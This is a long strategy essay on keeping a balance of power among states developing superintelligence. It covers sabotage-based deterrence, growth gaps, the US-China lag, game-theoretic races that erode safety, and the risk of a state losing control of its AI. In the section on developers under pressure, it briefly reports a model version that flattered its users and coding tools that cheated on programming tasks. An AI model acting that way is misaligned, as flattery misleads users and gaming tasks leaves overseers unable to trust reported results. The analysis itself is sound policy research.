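Mazarr's strategy would protect society as well as the means of retaliation, so it wouldn't have all the benefits of the Cold War model. The loss is probably small as long as nuclear weapons work, since no disaster training would make a nuclear attack tolerable. It would be more serious if states came to rely on cyberattacks or pathogens for retaliation, because defenses against terrorists would also weaken that threat. Still, it would be strange to leave a population open to engineered diseases to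 reassure a rival. States could reduce the danger by building such defenses at about the same time, or by sharing some of them.

A country benefits from resilience even if its rivals do nothing in return. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes competition in AI as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handled accidents well could end up ahead of one with slightly better models. By contrast, MAIM and mutually assured compute destruction both need a rival to remain vulnerable, which the rival has good reason to resent.

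| Approach | What would discourage aggression | What happens to data centers | Speed of change it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | The threat of increasingly severe sabotage | They stay exposed, preferably far from cities | Fast, if there are months of warning |
| Mutually assured compute destruction | Losing computing power if the deal fails | They sit within a rival's reach | Only changes slower than detection and destruction |
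| Resilient Equilibrium | Secure retaliation, promises and reassurance | The owner hides, disperses and fortifies them | Gradual and uneven |
| AGI Rideout | Resilience and quick countermeasures | The owner fortifies, duplicates and disperses them | Any speed in principle, but followers must be able to catch up |

For states that already have superintelligence, resilience is the better foundation for a balance of power. Each state must believe that it could survive a surprise attack, and exposed superintelligences would make such an attack more tempting. But resilience does nothing to stop a reckless project in another country. Data centers protected so well that no rival could disable them would also be just as hard to disable if the state's own superintelligence escaped control.

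States might therefore protect the systems they need for retaliation and basic services, but leave the largest sites for training new models open to inspection and, in an emergency, to destruction. A rival could then disrupt the development of a much more capable system without disarming anyone. But the same chips can run an existing superintelligence or help create its successor, so a state could move forbidden research into its protected data centers. The compromise would work only if inspectors could tell the two uses apart without learning the military secrets stored in those data centers.

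## Whether rivals can stay level while AI speeds up growth

A state with secure nuclear forces and well-protected data centers could still drop out of a balance of power if a rival's technology and economy grew much faster than its own. Without attacking, the rival could build so many satellites, interceptors and drones that the slower-growing state lost its ability to retaliate.

A country with half its rival's wealth could probably still keep enough missiles and submarines to deter an attack. But the best reason to expect that it could still retaliate after being attacked is that both sides would have similar AI, so whatever helped the attacker would also help the defender. That argument fails if one side's technology is a hundred times better. A lasting balance therefore needs rough parity. Recursive self-improvement could destroy that parity, and so could automated industry, in which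 robots build factories that make more robots and production no longer depends on the number of human workers.

### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose a follower reaches every level of technology *L* months after the leader. If technology doubles every *D* months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

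The 3.6-month figure, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete, not national power. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times human experts on each task and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. An AI that can handle tasks three times as long doesn't make an army three times as strong, and nobody knows how to convert task length into military strength. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths that people extrapolate from them are 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees.

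However power is measured, faster growth means that rivals have to stay closer together in time. Suppose a balance can survive a gap of up to tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings. If power doubles every three years, the follower can be up to ten years behind. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the limit is one year, and if it doubles every week, the limit is a little over three weeks.

Steady exponential growth is the milder case, because AI that improves AI research might make each doubling come sooner than the last. The simplest model of this is hyperbolic growth, in which power is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*). Here *t* is the current date and *T* is the "blow-up date", when the formula reaches infinity. A follower *L* months behind has its own blow-up date *L* months later, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

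1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*)

If a rival lags six months behind, the leader is at 1.5 times the rival's level a year before the date when the leader's growth would become infinite, 2 times six months before, and 7 times one month before.

Real growth would eventually run into physical limits. The next table assumes that it stops at 100 units of power for both countries.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
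|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the leader's blow-up date | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 6 months before | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month before | 12 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 4 days before, when the leader reaches the limit | 100 | 2 | 51 |
| 3 months after the leader reaches the limit | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |
| 6 months after the leader reaches the limit | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The follower catches up completely if the leader leaves it alone. But for more than five months the leader has over ten times the follower's power, and it could use that time to disarm the follower or take something the follower can never get back.

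### Whether AI progress is feeding on itself

AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic has been making progress about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times faster. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

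A faster pace widens the gap between rivals even if it never leads to runaway growth. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 and the follower stayed six months behind, the leader would go from about 3.2 times the follower's level to about 10 times, and stay there. The gap keeps widening only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, breaks this feedback loop into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI supplies more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger than he had expected. The second step is less certain because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of chips could soon limit how much extra labor helps. He concludes that the loop may or may not lead to runaway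 growth. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster.

A small difference in the strength of the feedback loop would have a large effect on the gap between rivals. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the follower stays six months behind throughout, so the leader starts at about 1.4 times the follower's level. If each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the leader is at about 2.7 times the follower's level after six doublings. If each takes 25 percent longer, because returns to research are diminishing, the ratio falls to about 1.1, which is close to parity.

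METR's November tests give some reason to expect that judgment will be a bottleneck. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends on this kind of judgment, the need for human researchers may limit its pace for a while. Counting on that for long would be risky, because models are improving quickly at tasks that computers can check.

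### How far apart the United States and China are

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. A US government center estimates that one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is eight months behind and that the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the center probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. One reason is export controls on chips, and another is a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

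The race looks closer when measured by test scores. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent.

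These figures are compatible with a lag of seven months. Two models can both score above 90 percent on a test even if one can do much harder work, because the test has too few hard questions to separate them. At METR's doubling time, a seven-month lead would correspond to the leading model completing tasks nearly four times as long. A 3 percent gap in scores therefore does not show that the two countries are about to have equal power.

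The gap in computing power is probably more important. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much as China in May 2025. With identical models, a country with five times as many chips could run about five times as many AI researchers, engineers and hackers. But Caixin notes that China leads in robots, which could matter more than chips once AI starts building factories.

### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

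In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves out military responses and calls his conclusions tentative.

He starts from the idea that AGI and robots would let a country turn output directly into more labor, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got bigger. Most economists don't expect AGI to have such a dramatic effect, as he acknowledges. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that an economy starting at *Y*₀ reaches

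*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after *t* years, where *k* sets the speed of the process.

Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and initially grows at 10 percent a year, while everyone else has 40 percent and initially grows at 6.7 percent. The leader's share reaches 67 percent after five years, 86 percent after nine, and 98 percent about five weeks before the end of the tenth year. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60 percent.

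If other countries trade freely with one another, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them on its own. The United States has about 25 percent, so the others would act as a single economy with 75 percent and outgrow it. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could pass the halfway mark, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

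No country is self-sufficient, so cutting off trade would be expensive. An isolated United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. But if a sudden break cut every country's output by two-thirds, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also threaten a break to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. If the economy could double every few weeks, losing a month of growth would matter little compared with gaining permanent dominance.

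A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have an overwhelming advantage. Expansion into space would not change the balance if a country with 60 percent of world output could claim only 60 percent of the solar system. But expansion could make a temporary lead permanent. In the table of hyperbolic growth, the follower catches up when both countries reach the limits of technology, but it could never do so if the leader had spent the months before that claiming nearly all the available energy.

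Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies, since it would make everyone poorer, including Americans. A small group that had seized power might do it, and so might an alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. Export controls on AI chips are a modest start to such an effort. The political language is already competitive. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), written by the administration's economists, quotes the president's promise that America will win the AI race.

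Members of a winning alliance would also have reason to worry, because if 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or enforceable promises might hold the alliance together, and a single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop any faction from breaking away.

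### When a head start becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models when an early lead grows and when it fades. A leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower has no realistic way to close it. The model compares two blocs on the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In one feedback loop, wider use of AI yields experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. In another, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use still more AI.

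A simplified version of the model shows the condition for the first loop. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in technology and *z* its advantage in deployment, both measured as logarithms of ratios. Imitation erodes them at rates *a* and *b*. Deployment improves technology at rate *β*, and technology increases deployment at rate *ρ*:

*dx*/*dt* = −*ax* + *βz*

*dz*/*dt* = *ρx* − *bz*

The gap grows if *βρ* > *ab*. Suppose the leader starts twice as good at both, and *a* and *b* are 0.2. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, its lead shrinks to about 1.4 to 1 after seven years. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.3, its lead grows to 4 to 1 after seven years and about 16 to 1 after fourteen. A decisive advantage then develops even though rivals constantly copy the technology and AI never directly improves itself.

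Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the gap eventually closed. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. A longer head start made these hundredfold gaps more common but hardly affected whether the gap closed. About 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps involved a self-reinforcing technological lead, and those gaps took an average of ten years to develop.

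The percentages are weak evidence of how likely this is in reality. Sytsma drew the strength of technological feedback evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, where a positive value means that being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. More than 60 percent of the simulations therefore assumed such feedback. He presents the results as a way to explore uncertainty rather than as forecasts, and the model leaves out alliances and loss of control.

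His results on intervention are more informative. In these simulations, the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own, by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. When the lead wasn't self-reinforcing, a strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases. When it was, the policy worked in only 12 percent, and acting earlier helped more than acting more forcefully. A follower would therefore have to act before it was sure it was in trouble, which is also when a preventive attack would be most tempting. It might have no means of acting other than an attack. At present the leader restricts the follower's chips, and a country with a fifth of its rival's income would find it hard to restrict the leader's.

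### What could pull rivals back together

Followers can copy technologies that leaders had to discover, which is one reason Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. Copying has been easy in AI. DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on techniques that American companies had developed. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy access to a company's AI and train their own models on its outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart.

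Developers help lagging countries catch up faster by publishing their models' weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on an independent index, behind two American models. A country that had fallen behind could use such a model without spying on anyone. But developers might stop publishing weights once their models could design weapons.

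A country that falls behind might have to rely on espionage to keep up. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps its weights too. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI in case China develops it first. A successful theft could erase in a day a lead that took years to build, and a country that stole the leader's latest technology every six months would never be more than about six months behind.

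However, stealing AI secrets may become harder just when it matters most. One reader, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, argued that leaks would nearly stop once AIs replaced human researchers, because nobody with valuable secrets would be left to bribe or recruit. A more advanced AI could also defend its computers against a less advanced attacker. The reader thought that even a small country with a head start of months or years could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That seems too confident, since the country would still need chips, energy and factories, but the point about spying is good.

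Trade would spread advanced robots and the factories that build them across countries. Suppose American companies have the best AI. Most of the factories, workers and raw materials it could use are in other countries, so the companies would earn the most by selling its services there. An American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany, and production would remain spread around the world. If Washington banned the sales, Chinese AI companies might take the customers. This effect is much stronger between allies than between enemies, though, and a government would be most reluctant to supply a rival with its own superintelligence.

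Physical bottlenecks also help a follower, by slowing the leader. Davidson has estimated that the stock of factories and machines might double in about a year after AGI arrives. If power depended mainly on that stock, a leader six months ahead would have only 1.4 times the follower's power, even if its software was far better. He now thinks the stock could double faster if software improved explosively first, and that the doubling time might eventually fall as low as a few weeks. The follower's safety would then depend on how quickly the leader could turn its better software into machines.

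Even a country that matched its rival's models might not catch up economically. Sytsma points out in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that efficient models like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in how widely a country uses AI, and that they do nothing for the gap in infrastructure. Stolen weights are of limited use to a country without enough chips to run them.

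### How much of a lead turns into power

The CNAS report describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

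Losing control of AGI would probably weaken the country that got it first. A badly managed accident or severe unrest could too, for example if many people lost their jobs and turned against the government. Even without such setbacks, a good missile defense design is worth little to a country that can't afford to build the system.

The size of the gap that the balance could survive depends on how the follower plans to retaliate. Its cyberweapons might stop working once the leader is a few months ahead, while submarines and smuggled bombs could remain a threat for much longer. But a hundredfold gap in income would strain any defense. A leader that spent 10 percent of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income every year. Interceptors that look absurdly expensive today might then be a minor item in its budget.

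Gradual progress, which Mazarr expects, would give followers time to copy the leader before the gap grew that large. If doubling times were measured in weeks, rivals could keep a balance only by making the same advances at almost the same time or by agreeing to slow down together.

A country that slowed down alone would give up a lot of economic growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates that if a country went without autonomous AI agents until 2045, greater safety and other benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times its current annual output to make up for the lost growth. That estimate doesn't include the danger of facing a much stronger rival, and this danger would give even a cautious government a reason to cut corners on safety.

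## Why racing states accept a higher risk of losing control

A state that spends longer on safety gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. If it wins the race, it keeps most of the benefits, but if it loses control of its AI, its rivals may suffer as much as it does. Researchers who have modeled this race disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can make rivals careful.

### How rivalry erodes safety

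Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

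Suppose skill ranges from 0 to 1.5. If each team chooses its best level of safety given what the others do, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

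A team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful. The race is safer when teams are less hostile to one another, because they have less to gain from beating their rivals.

More surprisingly, teams can take greater risks when they all know everyone's skill. The best team's lead then limits how safe it can be. If *e* is 1 and its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. Two teams that have no idea how close the race is would each choose a safety level of 0.75.

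These patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own, as the last row shows. More teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own skill. With *e* at 0.5 and skill ranging up to 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most skilled of five teams is seldom weak.

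Rivals need rough parity to keep one of them from dominating, but the model suggests that the winner takes the least care when the race is close. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar in a model of two states that can either pause safely or race with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Nearly equal states are the most tempted to race. A larger lead does not guarantee safety either. The leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing, because cutting corners is its only chance to overtake.

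### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*: states may race just as hard however terrible the disaster would be. In his model, two states compete to deploy an AGI worth *V*. It works safely with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The first state to deploy pays a cost *I* and leaves its rival a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

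Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of working, and the loser gets nothing.

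| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Each state wants to deploy first, even though it expects to lose 130 by doing so and would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of AGI's worth that produces this result the "suicide region". In the example with *D* at 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Below 12.5, neither state gains by going first. Above 262.5, deploying is worth the risk to a state even if it has no rival. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the AGI was worth 512.5. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region. If *D* rises to 10,000, the top moves to about 2,500 while the bottom stays at 12.5.

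With the same numbers, a state in a nuclear standoff does better to hold back. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, and *D* the damage from retaliation. Striking is again worth −130, but waiting is worth 0, because the peace continues. A larger *D* makes striking even less attractive. In Tan's race, a state that waits is still exposed to the risk its rival takes.

This contrast depends on his assumption that the rival will certainly deploy. Nuclear deterrence also works badly when a state is sure that its rival is about to strike, as in the earlier crisis game. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability *r*, and that nothing happens if neither state deploys. With *D* at 1,000, the expected loss from waiting is 200*r*, so deploying is better only if *r* is above 65 percent. With *D* at 10,000, *r* has to be above 96.5 percent. So a worse catastrophe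 does give a state more reason to hold back if there is a reasonable chance that its rival will too.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of working but its rival's has only 70 percent. With *D* at 1,000, letting the rival deploy means an expected loss of 300, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. With *D* at 10,000, the advantage is 1,070, so a worse catastrophe gives the state more reason to race. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their projects by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Two governments could easily believe this about each other.

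He also doubts that a smaller disaster would work as a warning. It might convince both states that *D* is larger than they thought, but it would not change the prize for winning. His conclusion is too strong if the disaster also made each state expect the other to slow down, since that would lower *r*.

### Penalizing the winner or sharing the prize

One of Tan's remedies is to penalize only the state that deploys. Nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, so each state would deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, forfeiting more than 70 would remove the advantage of going first. If the penalty applied only when an AI failed, it would have to be 2,000, twice the harm to each state, to make a state wait as long as the planner would. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much, but smaller penalties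 would still help.

It is hard to see who would hold a superpower's deposit. A state that expected to dominate the world might also consider losing the money a reasonable price for winning.

The other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. If the loser in the example received 45 percent, the winner's share would be worth 8 more than the loser's, which is less than the 10 a state loses by deploying. Neither state would then want to go first just to beat the other. The loser's share would have to be about 49 percent to make both states as cautious as the planner.

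A promise to share runs into the commitment problem, since the winner may no longer need to keep it. Even without a promise, though, a loser with a secure nuclear force would at least keep its territory and its government, so coming second would be less disastrous. This is another reason to want each state to be able to retaliate, because a state that can survive losing a race can be more careful during it.

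Tan also considers reliable monitoring. A state that could see its rival was years from AGI could safely take its time, but one that saw its rival about to finish might rush out its own unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with some form of prize-sharing.

### When restraint can hold

Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, both countries can settle on careful development once the shared harm from acceleration, *c*, exceeds the gain from accelerating alone.

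The shared cost cancels out in this model too, but only if the rival accelerates. In the same example, accelerating is then worth 24 more than being careful whether *c* is 10 or 40, because the country suffers the shared cost whatever it does. Tan's states are always in this position. The main differences in what the two models assume are these:

| | Tan | Abraham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does if a state holds back | It deploys | It may hold back too |
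| When a catastrophe can happen | Whenever anyone deploys | Only if someone accelerates |
| What the loser gets | Almost nothing | A positive payoff, *B* |

The assumption about whether the rival might wait matters most. Giving the loser in Tan's model a larger payoff would weaken the race, but the size of the catastrophe would still not affect a country's decision. It would if there were even a modest chance that the rival will wait. The assumption about careful development also matters, because it gives the countries in the RAND model a safe outcome to aim for. In Tan's model, more research makes AGI safer, but a country must still choose at the end between taking the gamble and letting the rival take it.

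*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a disaster would have to be for mutual restraint to work. A 10 percent chance is enough if a disaster would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 percent is enough if it would be 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman add that anyone who accepts the usual argument for racing should think the risk is high, because a leap in capability sudden enough to make winning decisive would also be the hardest to control.

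Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. In Armstrong's model, an official who thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction has a high value of *e* and would cut safety accordingly.

Tan points out that the United States and China sped up their AI programs in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of existential risk. His model predicts this, but so does the RAND model if leaders heard the warnings and thought the danger was small. Better evidence of danger would slow the race only if the RAND explanation is right.

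### What developers have done under pressure

Most of the evidence so far is about companies. In his 2025 essay for Perry World House, Miles Brundage argues that companies were already cutting corners. They typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held finished models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain some of the change. But if they explained all of it, we would expect companies to have fixed more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely available coding tools were cheating on programming tasks.

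Brundage also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. These clauses show how a single careless competitor could lower everyone's standards. But they also suggest that the companies were willing to be careful as long as their rivals were, which is how a country behaves in the RAND model when *c* is high.

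The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that delay a release for more testing lose ground to less cautious competitors, and that countries may face the same trade-off. Competition has not eliminated caution, however. The report also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence yet on how well these work over time.

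In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes these events and the objection that government limits might mainly protect established companies from competition. The calls suggest that leading developers would slow down if their rivals did too, though expressing support for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

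Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to several layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster.

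Gan models three companies going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximizes their joint interests, it takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

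The comparisons between policies are more useful. If every company devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. If one company slowed alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and risk would fall much less than under the common rule. Gan also considers companies that publish every discovery immediately. None could get ahead, so they would slow to the same pace as under the rule. Rival governments would find such openness very hard to accept, because the discoveries would also help the other side build weapons.

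Companies are an imperfect guide to how states will behave, because a government has more to lose from coming second but is also responsible for its citizens' lives and can spend money without having to earn it back. Brundage thinks neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, though today's rivalry obscures this common interest.

In Tan's model, this interest can be strong enough to stop a state from racing. Suppose *D* is 1,000, and a state thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's has a 90 percent chance. It expects to lose 130 by deploying first and only 100 by letting the rival deploy, so it holds back. A state might therefore benefit from giving its rival safety techniques and showing the rival how careful it is being.

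### Racing to upgrade a superintelligence

Most of these models describe a race that ends when somebody wins. Once several states have superintelligence, however, each would be trying to build a better version before its rivals do, and one victory would not necessarily end the race.

Tan's cancellation effect is weaker in a race to upgrade, because both states can gamble. In his model, only one state deploys, so a state that holds back merely exchanges its own gamble for its rival's. Suppose that both states can upgrade, and that each upgrade carries a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 10,000. If only the rival upgrades, the risk is 2 percent, and if both do, it is about 4 percent. By holding back, a state therefore avoids an expected loss of about 200. The worse the catastrophe, the more reason it has to hold back, even if it is certain that the rival won't.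 In a discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the essay's author similarly argues that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, pausing might be best whatever the rival did.

States would still take too many risks, because each would ignore the harm to the other. A state would go ahead with an upgrade if it stood to gain 300 and lose 200, even though the two states together would lose 400.

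Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to describing a race without a finish line. They wrote it for two competing firms but think it may also apply to the United States and China. Both firms can keep improving their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the better AI exceeds what safety research can handle. The firms can race or advance only as fast as safety research does.

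Suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 30 percent a year and cuts its rival's by 20 percent a year, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Also suppose the risk of disaster beyond the line is constant.

| Risk of disaster beyond the line | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 5% to 15% a year | Either racing or restraint |
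| Above 15% a year | Restraint, but not constant racing |

The low-risk case may be the most worrying, because at a 4 percent annual risk of disaster, the firms would keep racing even though one within twenty years was more likely than not. They accept this because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster, and racing raises those profits enough to justify the risk to them. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would be more willing to slow down. Faster safety research would also help, since states would give up less growth by holding AI development to the pace of that research.

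If the firms can hide new systems for a while, restraint becomes harder to maintain in the middle range of risk, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, learning that the race is close only encourages teams to gamble, because they choose their level of safety once and can't respond to their rivals afterwards. Rival superintelligent states would probably watch one another for years, so transparency should usually make them safer. It could become dangerous again if one state saw that the other was about to make a decisive breakthrough.

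How much the original race resembles the later one depends on what a state loses by falling one upgrade behind. If it loses some trade and influence for six months, it has time to test its next system properly. But if technology is doubling every few weeks and a delay could leave the state unable to retaliate, each upgrade becomes another race.

Unlike today's developers, a state could use a superintelligence it still controlled to help check its successor. Partly for this reason, Gan's model includes no further risk of losing control once AI surpasses human experts. But the checks would take time and computing power that the state could spend on the upgrade itself. A state that feared its rival might allow its superintelligence only a week for checks that should take a year.

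A balance of power could also limit how many states a disaster harms, if other states' superintelligences could contain a failure in the country where it began. In Tan's example with *D* at 1,000, suppose the whole loss fell on the state that deployed. Deploying would still be worth −130, but a state would now lose nothing by letting its rival deploy, so each would hold back. But containment might also make failure seem less frightening. If it reduced the loss to 300, deploying would be worth 10, and a state would take the gamble even without a rival.

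## What happens if one state loses control of its superintelligence

Rivals' threats of punishment can't prevent a government from losing control of its superintelligence, because deterrence only restrains what a government chooses to do, and no government chooses to lose control.

Threats can still influence how careful a government is. Suppose a state has a 3 percent chance each year of losing control, and could reduce it to 1 percent by testing new systems for longer. If rivals could observe the testing, they might use sanctions or the threat of sabotage to make the state test for longer, much as they would under MAIM. Threats could not remove the remaining 1 percent risk. They may also have little further effect on a state that accepts such risks because it fears falling behind, since it already expects to suffer badly in an accident.

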